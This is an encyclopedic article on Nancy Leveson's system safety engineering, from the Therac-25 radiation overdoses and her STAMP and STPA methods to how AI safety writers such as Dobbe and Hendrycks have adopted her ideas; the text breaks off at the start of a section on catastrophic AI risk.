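# Nancy Leveson, system safety engineering and its use in AI safety

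## System safety and the Therac-25 accidents

Nancy Leveson is a computer scientist and safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. Her field is system safety, an engineering discipline that began in the US missile programmes of the 1950s. Its practitioners look for hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss, such as death or injury, under unfavourable conditions. They try to design out or control these hazards, from a system's first concept to its disposal.

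Until then, engineers had mostly worked by "fly-fix-fly", investigating an accident, fixing its cause and writing the fix into their standards. That suits designs that change slowly. The Atlas and Titan missiles were new, very complex and carried nuclear warheads, so learning from one accident at a time was too dangerous. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos, as Leveson recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The designers of one silo elevator had considered only raising a fuelled missile for launch. The first time a crew brought one back down, it fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. After such losses, the Air Force made the Minuteman missile the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract.

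Reliability, as distinct from safety, is the probability that a component does what its specification requires. Leveson gives the example of a spacecraft valve in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013). An engineer can work out the valve's reliability by examining it, but calling it "safe" is meaningless without knowing what surrounds it. She applied this thinking to software in "Software Safety: Why, What, and How" (1986), where she argued that engineers had to build safety into the software and also keep the whole system safe despite the errors that would remain in the code. Two months before the paper came out in June 1986, a computer-controlled radiation machine in Texas had given a fatal overdose to its second patient in three weeks.

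### The machine and the six overdoses

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors, put it on the market in late 1982. Clinics installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account. Clark Turner was Leveson's doctoral student and also an attorney, and the two worked from lawsuit depositions, letters and regulators' memos. They had few other sources because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*. Their account of AECL's internal management is therefore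 partly inference.

The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it sent electrons directly into the patient, using scanning magnets to spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. Because the filter absorbed most of the X-rays, this mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. It also had a "field-light" position, with a mirror and an ordinary light for lining up the patient, in which the beam was never supposed to come on. The basic hazard was that the X-ray-strength beam could come on while the turntable was out of its X-ray position, with nothing to weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

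The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically stop the beam) to guard against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

A usual single treatment dose is about 200 rads, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner give the following history.

| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome | AECL's first response |
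|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm | Told the clinic's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | She died of her cancer in November; the radiation had ruined her hip | Suspected a microswitch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer and tissue death, later repaired by surgery | Ruled out both the machine and the operator |
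| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis, then death after five months | Suggested an electrical problem in the hospital |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in AECL's simulation | Death after three weeks | Could not at first reproduce the fault |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Death in April of a patient already terminally ill | Looked for a hardware fault, then found one in the software |

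All these doses are rough. When different clinics simulated the faults, their machines delivered very different amounts.

### The Tyler fault

The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was experienced and typed fast. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed "beam ready". She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units delivered out of 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she always did after a pause. The patient had just felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

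After the second Tyler accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to repeat her keystrokes until the malfunction recurred. It happened only when he typed quickly. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce it, and Hager explained that the engineer was editing too slowly.

The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. It worked like this, in the reconstruction that Leveson and Turner based on AECL's description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

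1. The operator typed a mode, and the program stored mode and energy together in a two-byte variable that several tasks shared.
2. The data-entry routine read one of the two bytes, loaded the beam settings for X-rays, and began setting the machine's bending magnets. This took about 8 seconds.
3. During those seconds a delay routine ran once for each magnet. It looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off itself at the end of its first run. For the rest of the 8 seconds the program ignored edits.
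4. The operator corrected "x" to "e" within this interval. A separate task read the other byte and turned the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings stayed as they were.
5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, checked whether the operator had completed the form, and moved on. The variable it checked recorded only that the cursor had at some point reached the bottom of the screen.

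The program did not compare the beam settings with the turntable position, so the patient received an unscanned electron beam at high current. The radiation saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. The operator therefore saw an underdose and tried again.

### The Yakima fault

In January 1987, a patient at Yakima was to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have turned it back for treatment. The console showed "beam ready", and he switched the beam on. After five or six seconds, the machine paused with no dose on the display, and he pressed "P".

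While the program waited for the set-up to finish, a routine ran several hundred times in an ordinary treatment. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the position of the upper collimator, in effect the position of the turntable, only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on at its full 25 million electron volts with neither target nor scanning magnets in its path. AECL made a small correction, changing the routine to give Class3 a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one.

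Nobody knows which of these faults, if any, caused the first three accidents. Leveson and Turner thought a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident too, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima.

### AECL's search for a single fault

In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, which starts from a hazard and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. It noted, correctly, that software does not wear out. The analysis therefore treated computer errors as coming only from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹,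 without justifying either number. At Tyler, a failure much like selecting the wrong mode happened twice in three weeks on one machine.

AECL's response to the Hamilton accident showed the same habit of mind. The machine had stopped after five seconds, showing "no dose", and the operator had pressed "P" repeatedly until it shut down. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position, and found that a single broken connection could make the position ambiguous. AECL redesigned the switch logic and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It conceded to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

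The claimed improvement in safety did harm because hospital staff relied on it. When the first Yakima patient developed striped burns that December, the staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed the accelerator could malfunction, given so large an improvement in safety. AECL certainly knew about the Hamilton accident, but it wrote to Yakima that apparently no other patient had suffered similar damage and, according to Hager, told Tyler in March that it knew of no overexposures.

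Regulators recognized more of the problem than AECL did, but they were slow to act. The FDA had allowed the Therac-25 onto the market after only a notification, the procedure for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones. Its accident-reporting rules applied to manufacturers but not hospitals. In November 1985 Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end a treatment, so that an operator could not press "P" to continue. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended an independent device, a potentiometer, to verify the turntable's position, and the Bureau also asked for an independent interlock. AECL installed neither at the time.

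Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to users advising them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective in May 1986, and demanded a plan of correction. AECL revised the plan five times. After Yakima, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use, and the recommendation lasted until August. The final plan contained a hardware circuit that shuts the beam off after a single excessive pulse, hardware interlocks on the turntable, and the potentiometer, which the consultant had first requested before the last four accidents.

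### Leveson and Turner's explanation

Leveson and Turner thought it nearly useless to blame the accidents on software error, because the only remedies would then be to write perfect software, which nobody can do, or to use no software at all. They instead examined everything that had allowed a coding mistake to lead to an overdose.

The Therac-25 lacked the hardware interlocks of the older Therac-20, and the two machines offer something close to a controlled comparison of the effect. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, and both machines contained the software fault behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived, after which the machine ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he worked out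 that beginners edited their entries in unusual ways and that certain sequences triggered the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits then kept the beam from coming on, so the error that killed two people in Tyler was only a nuisance in Chicago. This is strong evidence that safety is a property of the system and not of the software in it. It also shows that years of use without injury do not make code safe to reuse.

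The way the Therac-25's software was developed made errors likely. One programmer wrote it in assembly language over several years, with very little documentation, starting from the software of an older model, the Therac-6. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

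The operators had almost no way to catch an error. Error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number between 1 and 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless, and the Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. She had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

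There were also reports that nobody followed up. In June 1985, Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could operate in electron mode without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. The Marietta patient sued that autumn. AECL later told the FDA that it had first heard of the incident in March 1986, apart from "some rather odd questions" from Still. Clinics learned most of what they knew about the machine's problems from one another.

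Repairing errors one at a time repeated the fly-fix-fly approach that had been used with missiles. AECL's side has some merit, since the accidents at Tyler and the last one at Yakima would not have happened as they did if someone had found the two coding errors. But the FDA had meanwhile learned of at least two more software features that could accidentally expose patients. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented the Yakima overdose. Those changes went well beyond the Tyler bug and included a circuit to cut the beam independently of the software. It seems likely that a safeguard of this kind, rather than the repair of a different error, would have made the difference at Yakima.

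Leveson and Turner are less convincing when they call the user interface "a side issue". Ed Miller, who directed standards enforcement at the FDA's device centre, put the conflict between safe and user-friendly interfaces first among his lessons. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's recollection of the case, lists the poor interface and the obscure error message among the causes of two deaths. The accidents also favour the view that the interface mattered. At Tyler in March 1986 and at Yakima in 1987, the patient received a second burst because the machine let the operator continue after a serious malfunction by pressing one key.

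Leveson and Turner also warned against taking the Therac-25 as typical. More careful programming might have saved the patients at Tyler, but coding errors are unusual in computer-related accidents. Most such accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program meets a specification that leaves something out. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were if any fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and just as it began to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more careful programming would not have prevented the accident.

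### Thirty years later

In *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later*, Leveson (2017) revisited the causes identified in 1993 and judged that little had improved. Audit trails, which the Therac-25 lacked, had become common, but in fields such as aviation they produced so much data that engineers often noticed a dangerous trend only after an accident. Companies still replaced hardware interlocks with software, assumed that reused software was safer, and blamed operators for accidents that began in the design. Some newer safety-critical interfaces she had reviewed let an operator switch off alarms without showing the next operator that they were off. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment (an estimate built up from the failure probabilities of parts and events) to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur.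 She had praised how the FDA handled the Therac-25 once it understood the problem, but she found its later follow-through weak and thought it focused too much on reporting accidents rather than preventing them.

This is the judgment of one very experienced investigator, and she gives no counts to support it. Figures from the National Academies support it only loosely. Software failures accounted for 6% of US medical device recalls between 1983 and 1997 and for 11.3% between 1999 and 2005. But by 2006 more than half of the devices on the market involved software, so software's share of recalls could have grown even if the programs had not become worse.

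Leveson was most troubled that nearly all standards for safety-critical software still dealt with assurance, or showing that a program meets its requirements, when in her experience accidents almost always began with the requirements themselves. Engineers had many methods for checking code against a specification but few for working out what a safe specification must contain. She later developed a hazard analysis method, STPA, to try to fill this gap.

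## Safety as a control problem, from Safeware to STAMP and STPA

Leveson's first book, *Safeware* (1995), surveyed system safety as engineers then practised it. She called the basic trouble with software the "curse of flexibility". Software is free of the limits that physical materials place on a machine's complexity, so engineers can easily write a program whose behaviour they cannot predict. She also ranked backups and protective devices among the most expensive and least effective safety measures. Removing the hazard works better, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

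Leveson recalls in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that by about 2000 she was discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the analyses rested on too narrow an idea of what causes accidents.

### The case against chains of events

On the usual view, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next, and normally includes a broken part or a human mistake. Fault trees trace such chains backwards, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) traces them forwards, from possible component failures to their consequences. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that this view makes the choice of a "root cause" arbitrary and misses accidents in which nothing breaks.

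Leveson illustrates the arbitrariness of choosing a cause with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to fly the approach named Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart used that letter for the Rozo radio beacon, but in the computer it stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to another, including a captain who skipped a check, a chart that did not match the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so picking one may reveal more about the investigators than about the crash. The Colombian investigators blamed the crew. An American jury later assigned 75% of the responsibility to the airline, 17% to the company that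 supplied the navigation data and 8% to a maker of the automation.

A careful investigator could put all seven explanations into a fault tree, but Leveson objects that the method does not prompt anyone to look for them. Investigators can always trace an accident back one more event, and they tend to stop once they find someone to blame.

Neither the chemical reactor accident, in which the computer held the cooling water at a trickle, nor the loss of the Mars Polar Lander involved a broken part. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, a sensor produced spurious signals. The software treated them as touchdown and shut off the engines in midair. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so a second computer running the same program would have shut off the engines too.

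### STAMP

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Parts break, people make mistakes and conditions change, and an accident happens when the system does not keep the effects within safe limits.

Those limits are called safety constraints. In the reactor, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst was flowing into the vessel. The software therefore had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve every time, but the programmers had never received such a rule.

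A control structure enforces the constraints. It is a hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators through managers and companies to regulators and legislatures. Each level limits what the level below may do and needs feedback on whether the limits hold. Leveson took much of this from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose model dealt mainly with running a plant. She extended it to the plant's design and its technical equipment.

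Every controller also needs a process model, an internal picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat's model may have one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's mental model has many. The controller uses the model to choose its commands and uses feedback to keep the model up to date. Leveson holds that system accidents, which arise from interactions among components, most often happen because a process model no longer matches reality.

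An accident in an Air Force system shows how this happens. An operator commanded a relief valve to open and saw the "open" light come on. The light was wired to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved, and the valve was still shut. The operator reasonably relied on the light and did not use the backup valve, and the system exploded.

Feedback can also go missing at higher levels. The Canadian province of Ontario closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and private companies took over the work. Nobody required them to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so the officials who were supposed to oversee the water supply lost the information they needed. In the town of Walkerton, 2,400 people then fell ill from contaminated water and seven died (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

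Control can also weaken gradually, without anyone deciding to accept more danger. Demand for the dangerous chemical that Union Carbide made at Bhopal, India, dropped sharply after 1981, and the plant began to lose money. Under pressure to cut losses, its managers halved the maintenance and operating staff, postponed repairs and shut down refrigeration. In December 1984 a worker washed out some pipes without inserting a disk meant to seal them off, and the gas release that followed was the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson thinks another mistake would have caused the accident if this one had not. She cannot prove that, but a similar leak had occurred the year before.

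Dulac and colleagues describe a comparable drift at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Successful launches raised expectations of more launches, while budget cuts and schedule pressure reduced the safety effort. The reductions looked harmless because accidents usually take time to follow, and this encouraged further reductions.

STAMP can describe almost any accident as a loss of control, even one that starts with a worn-out part, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would count against it. The better test is whether people who use STAMP find dangers that others miss. Leveson needed practical methods for applying it before it could be tested this way.

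### Engineering a Safer World and CAST

*Engineering a Safer World* supplied those methods, along with advice on design, operations and management. Its method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). The investigator identifies the constraints that failed, then goes through the control structure level by level and asks why each controller's actions had seemed sensible at the time.

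Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), applies this to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Pressure rose, and a protective system, working as designed, closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high, and many investigators would have stopped there. But the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and the control system was set up for normal running, not for start-up. Everyone also believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

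The facts came from the Dutch Safety Board's report, which Leveson praises. Organizing them with CAST exposed questions that the report had left open, such as why the designers had not included an emergency stop.

### STPA applied to the Therac-25's "beam on" command

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for the same kinds of flaw before an accident. They can begin before a detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap. Leveson's 2011 book divided the core of the method into two steps, and her later version has four. The analysis below is a reconstruction that applies the four steps to the facts Leveson and Turner established. It is modeled on the book's example of a high-voltage power source behind a door.

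Step 1 is to identify the losses and hazards. The losses to prevent are a patient's injury or death from radiation, and harm from a tumour left untreated. The hazards are a beam stronger or more concentrated than prescribed, and a dose that is too low. The overdose hazard leads to the constraint that the X-ray-strength beam must be off unless the turntable is confirmed to be in the X-ray position. A constraint that only required the beam to be off when the turntable is in the wrong position would leave out the case in which the computer cannot determine the position. Leveson makes the same point about the door, which a controller may register as open, closed or unknown.

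Step 2 is to model the control structure. The operator enters a prescription and gives commands to the computer, which controls the beam, the magnets and the turntable. Microswitches report the turntable's position to the computer, and ion chambers report the dose. The operator depends on the console, a video monitor and an intercom. Above the operator and computer are the clinic, the manufacturer AECL and the regulators. The computer's process model has to include the turntable position, the beam settings, the prescription and the dose delivered so far.

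**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each example leads to a constraint on the design.

| Type | Example for "beam on" | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The computer leaves the beam off but records the session as complete | The computer must report every dose it did not deliver |
| Given when unsafe | The computer turns on the X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the electron or field-light position | No beam without confirmation of the turntable position |
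| Given too early, too late or out of order | After a pause, the computer turns the beam on again before anyone knows what dose the patient has received | No restart until a reliable measurement of the dose exists |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer keeps the beam on after delivering the prescribed dose | An independent device must cut the beam at a set limit |

The first row depends on which losses the analyst lists. An analyst who listed only overdoses would mark a missing "beam on" command as harmless.

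In **step 4, loss scenarios**, the analyst works round the control loop and asks how each unsafe action could come about. The beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place for several reasons. The computer's process model might be inconsistent, as at Tyler, where one part of the program had registered the operator's correction and another had not. The program might skip the position check, as at Yakima in 1987. A microswitch might give an ambiguous signal, as AECL suspected it had at Hamilton. Or the computer might order the turntable to move without checking that it had.

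The designers let operators restart the treatment after small deviations because the beam was often slightly out of tune. According to *System Safety*, a teaching account of the case, the software could also allow a retry when the measured beam was "hardly there". Since a massive overdose also produced a low reading, the machine could allow a retry in its most dangerous condition.

This reconstruction has the benefit of hindsight, and it does not show that anyone using STPA in 1983 would have found the byte that rolled over to zero at Yakima. But an analyst would not have needed to find that error, because the second row of the table already requires a check on the turntable position, and the fourth requires a device that can stop the beam without the software.

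### Probabilistic risk assessment and the submarine programme

STPA does not produce a probability, and many engineers regard that as a serious weakness. A manager with money for either a better valve or a second pump needs to know which will reduce the danger more. Probabilistic risk assessment gives numbers that can be compared across designs. For valves and pumps with long failure records, the numbers have a sound basis, and other people can inspect and dispute the assumptions. STPA's list of unsafe control actions does not by itself show which to deal with first.

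Leveson's main objection is to the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a plant has five safeguards and each is out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are out of order at once is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If a single budget cut would disable all five, the chance is at least as high as that of the cut. At Bhopal, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of action at once. Analysts can include shared causes in their calculations, but only those they have thought of and can quantify.

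She also objects that the calculation leaves out design errors. An extensive probabilistic assessment of the Air Force's relief valves correctly found that both were unlikely to fail together, but it omitted the wiring of the indicator light. Leveson argues that anyone who knows enough about such an error to estimate its probability should simply fix it. This is convincing for software and wiring, but less so for wear, storms and other dangers that engineers can reduce but not remove.

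Leveson cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, to show that an organization can manage without such probabilities. The Navy created it in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, probably because a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. At the ship's last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints and found 14% of them substandard, but the ship still went to sea. SUBSAFE certifies a submarine only on facts that others can verify through observations, measurements or tests, which excludes probability estimates. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate group checks compliance.

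The Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. By 2017 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because only three of the 15 losses came after the Second World War. Even at that lower rate, the Navy could have expected to lose about nine more by 2017.

This is good evidence that SUBSAFE works, but weaker evidence against probabilistic assessment. The programme also brought in better components, strict inspection, constant training and independent oversight, and nobody can tell how much the ban on probabilities contributed. SUBSAFE also covers only the watertight hull and recovery from flooding. The uncertified submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968, is a poor comparison because the likely cause was one of its own torpedoes, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons.

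### Perrow and the limits of design

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed what became known as Normal Accident Theory. He argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have accidents, whatever safety methods are used. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can respond. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems with both properties where an accident would be catastrophic.

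His argument is strongest for safety devices, which add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson's 2004 paper gives a similar example from a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy, and none came from the control software, which was simpler.

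Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about redundancy but reply that Perrow considered no other remedy. Engineers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Designers also do not have to foresee every accident. A ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting why it might sink.

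This answers the claim that every safety measure makes a system more complex, but it does not fully answer Perrow. Organizations choose complex designs for the performance they offer, and where people will not give up that performance, his pessimism still has force. The shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, and after two decades engineers still did not fully understand why foam broke off its fuel tank. Dulac and colleagues themselves say that the acceptable level of risk is partly a moral and political question.

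Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep imperfect systems working, make a related criticism. A 2020 post on the blog Surfing Complexity explains their view that every design is incomplete and operators must fill the gaps, whereas Leveson considers it dangerous to depend on operators to do so. They disagree partly in emphasis, because she too values operators' ability to adapt when the designers' model is wrong.

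### Comparisons with older methods

The most detailed comparison is between STPA and HAZOP, the hazard and operability study long used in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant's pipes and equipment with guidewords such as "no flow" or "more than" and asks what each deviation could cause. In 2022 Jamal and colleagues compared the two methods on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertilizer plant. Leveson's 2026 paper summarizes their results.

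An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply valve when a unit called the methanator shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A qualified STPA team then analysed the same system without being told about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. This team identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that would have prevented it. It also found missing or unsafe logic in the automation, conflicting commands from different controllers, and shutdown functions likely to confuse operators. Both teams found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

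That is an impressive result from one system at one plant. Leveson does not say in her summary how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is unclear how many less useful ones came with the important finding.

Earlier comparisons gave similar results. Analysts using STPA on the US missile defence system found ways an accidental launch could happen that previous analyses had missed. Engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found every cause in the existing fault trees, plus others involving software and human error. Leveson's group took part in the spacecraft study, and neither comparison was a controlled experiment.

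In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than the other two methods, but it took people with little or no experience longer. Students working on small examples may not behave like professionals, and the extra time is a drawback for a company new to the method.

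In 2011 Leveson wrote that few formal comparisons existed. In 2026 she said there were still very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, and that the published ones often used simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams. STPA's advantage in finding software and control problems is plausible and has some experimental support, but its size is unknown. The studies also counted the hazards and requirements that analysts found, and did not measure whether companies went on to avoid accidents.

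## Why AI safety writers turned to system safety

Writers on AI began to borrow from Leveson in the early 2020s. Her field had spent decades studying software that causes harm while working as specified. An AI model can similarly pass every test its developers set and still hurt people once it is in use.

### Safety beyond the model

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticizes AI safety researchers for looking for safety inside the model, in its objective, inputs and parameters. He takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and pairs each with advice about AI.

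| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, not only in the model |
| Chains of events do not adequately describe accidents | Set safety constraints on people and institutions as well as technology |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Specify the system's goals, actions, feedback and process model |
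| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep the mental models of designers, operators and affected people in line |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software and the organizations behind it in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking, through audits, investigations and incident reports |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems without fear |

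Dobbe illustrates the point about reliability with predictive policing, in which police use a model to forecast crime. Researchers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. But officers still decide whom to stop, and they make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests then become data for retraining the model. Adjusting the model alone cannot break this loop, because the loop also depends on officers' decisions. Dobbe would therefore also analyse where the data comes from and how police use the forecasts.

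Dobbe's example of operator error is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most news coverage focused on the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, agreed that her role was the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Dobbe thinks stricter rules for drivers would not have been enough. He prefers designs that give operators time to act, show them their mistakes and let them recover.

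Dobbe's example for process models is less convincing. Dutch authorities, using a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and many fell deep into debt. Dobbe argues that the system acted on illegitimate inputs and had no model of what a false accusation does to a household. He argues that if its designers had included those effects, they would have seen the need for safeguards such as a proper route of appeal. This assumes the safeguards were missing through oversight, but the government may not have cared enough about false accusations to include them. Dobbe himself places the system within a policy that dehumanized the families. An agency that leaves false accusations off its list of losses will not find the hazard with STPA. Dobbe partly answers this by asking that vulnerable people have a say in setting the constraints.

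In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI (AI built for many uses not specified in advance). About a week later, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) accused them of mistaking reliability for safety. They had defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and their definition of a "system" included models, filters and interfaces but not the people using them. Their conclusion that no current method reliably prevents unsafe outputs was about how often a component fails, which is not enough to determine whether anyone gets hurt.

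He uses two examples to show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious user persecute a minority. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. The Therac-20 also shows that a system can be safe despite unreliable software, since its protective circuits reduced a potentially deadly software error to a nuisance. But pilots can tolerate a bad forecast only because they have other information, so an AI system's reliability matters a great deal when people can't independently check its output.

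Dobbe's criticism applies more to the report's emphasis than to its content as a whole. As he acknowledges, the report also includes malicious use and costly malfunctions in its definition of safety, and it discusses competitive pressure and the need for system safety approaches. He objects that the executive summary leaves out this last point.

Others have reached similar conclusions by way of Leveson's work. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, attended a STAMP workshop at MIT and came away arguing that people who talk about "AI safety" mistake a component for a system. His advice, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports it, is "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which seeks lessons for responsible AI in past disasters, cites her work repeatedly, including her account of SUBSAFE. (AUC is a common score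 for how well a model sorts cases into two classes.)

### Catastrophic risk

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) examines existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that writers on the subject had been doing hazard analysis without a proper method, and they hoped to take one from industries with long experience of dangerous technology.

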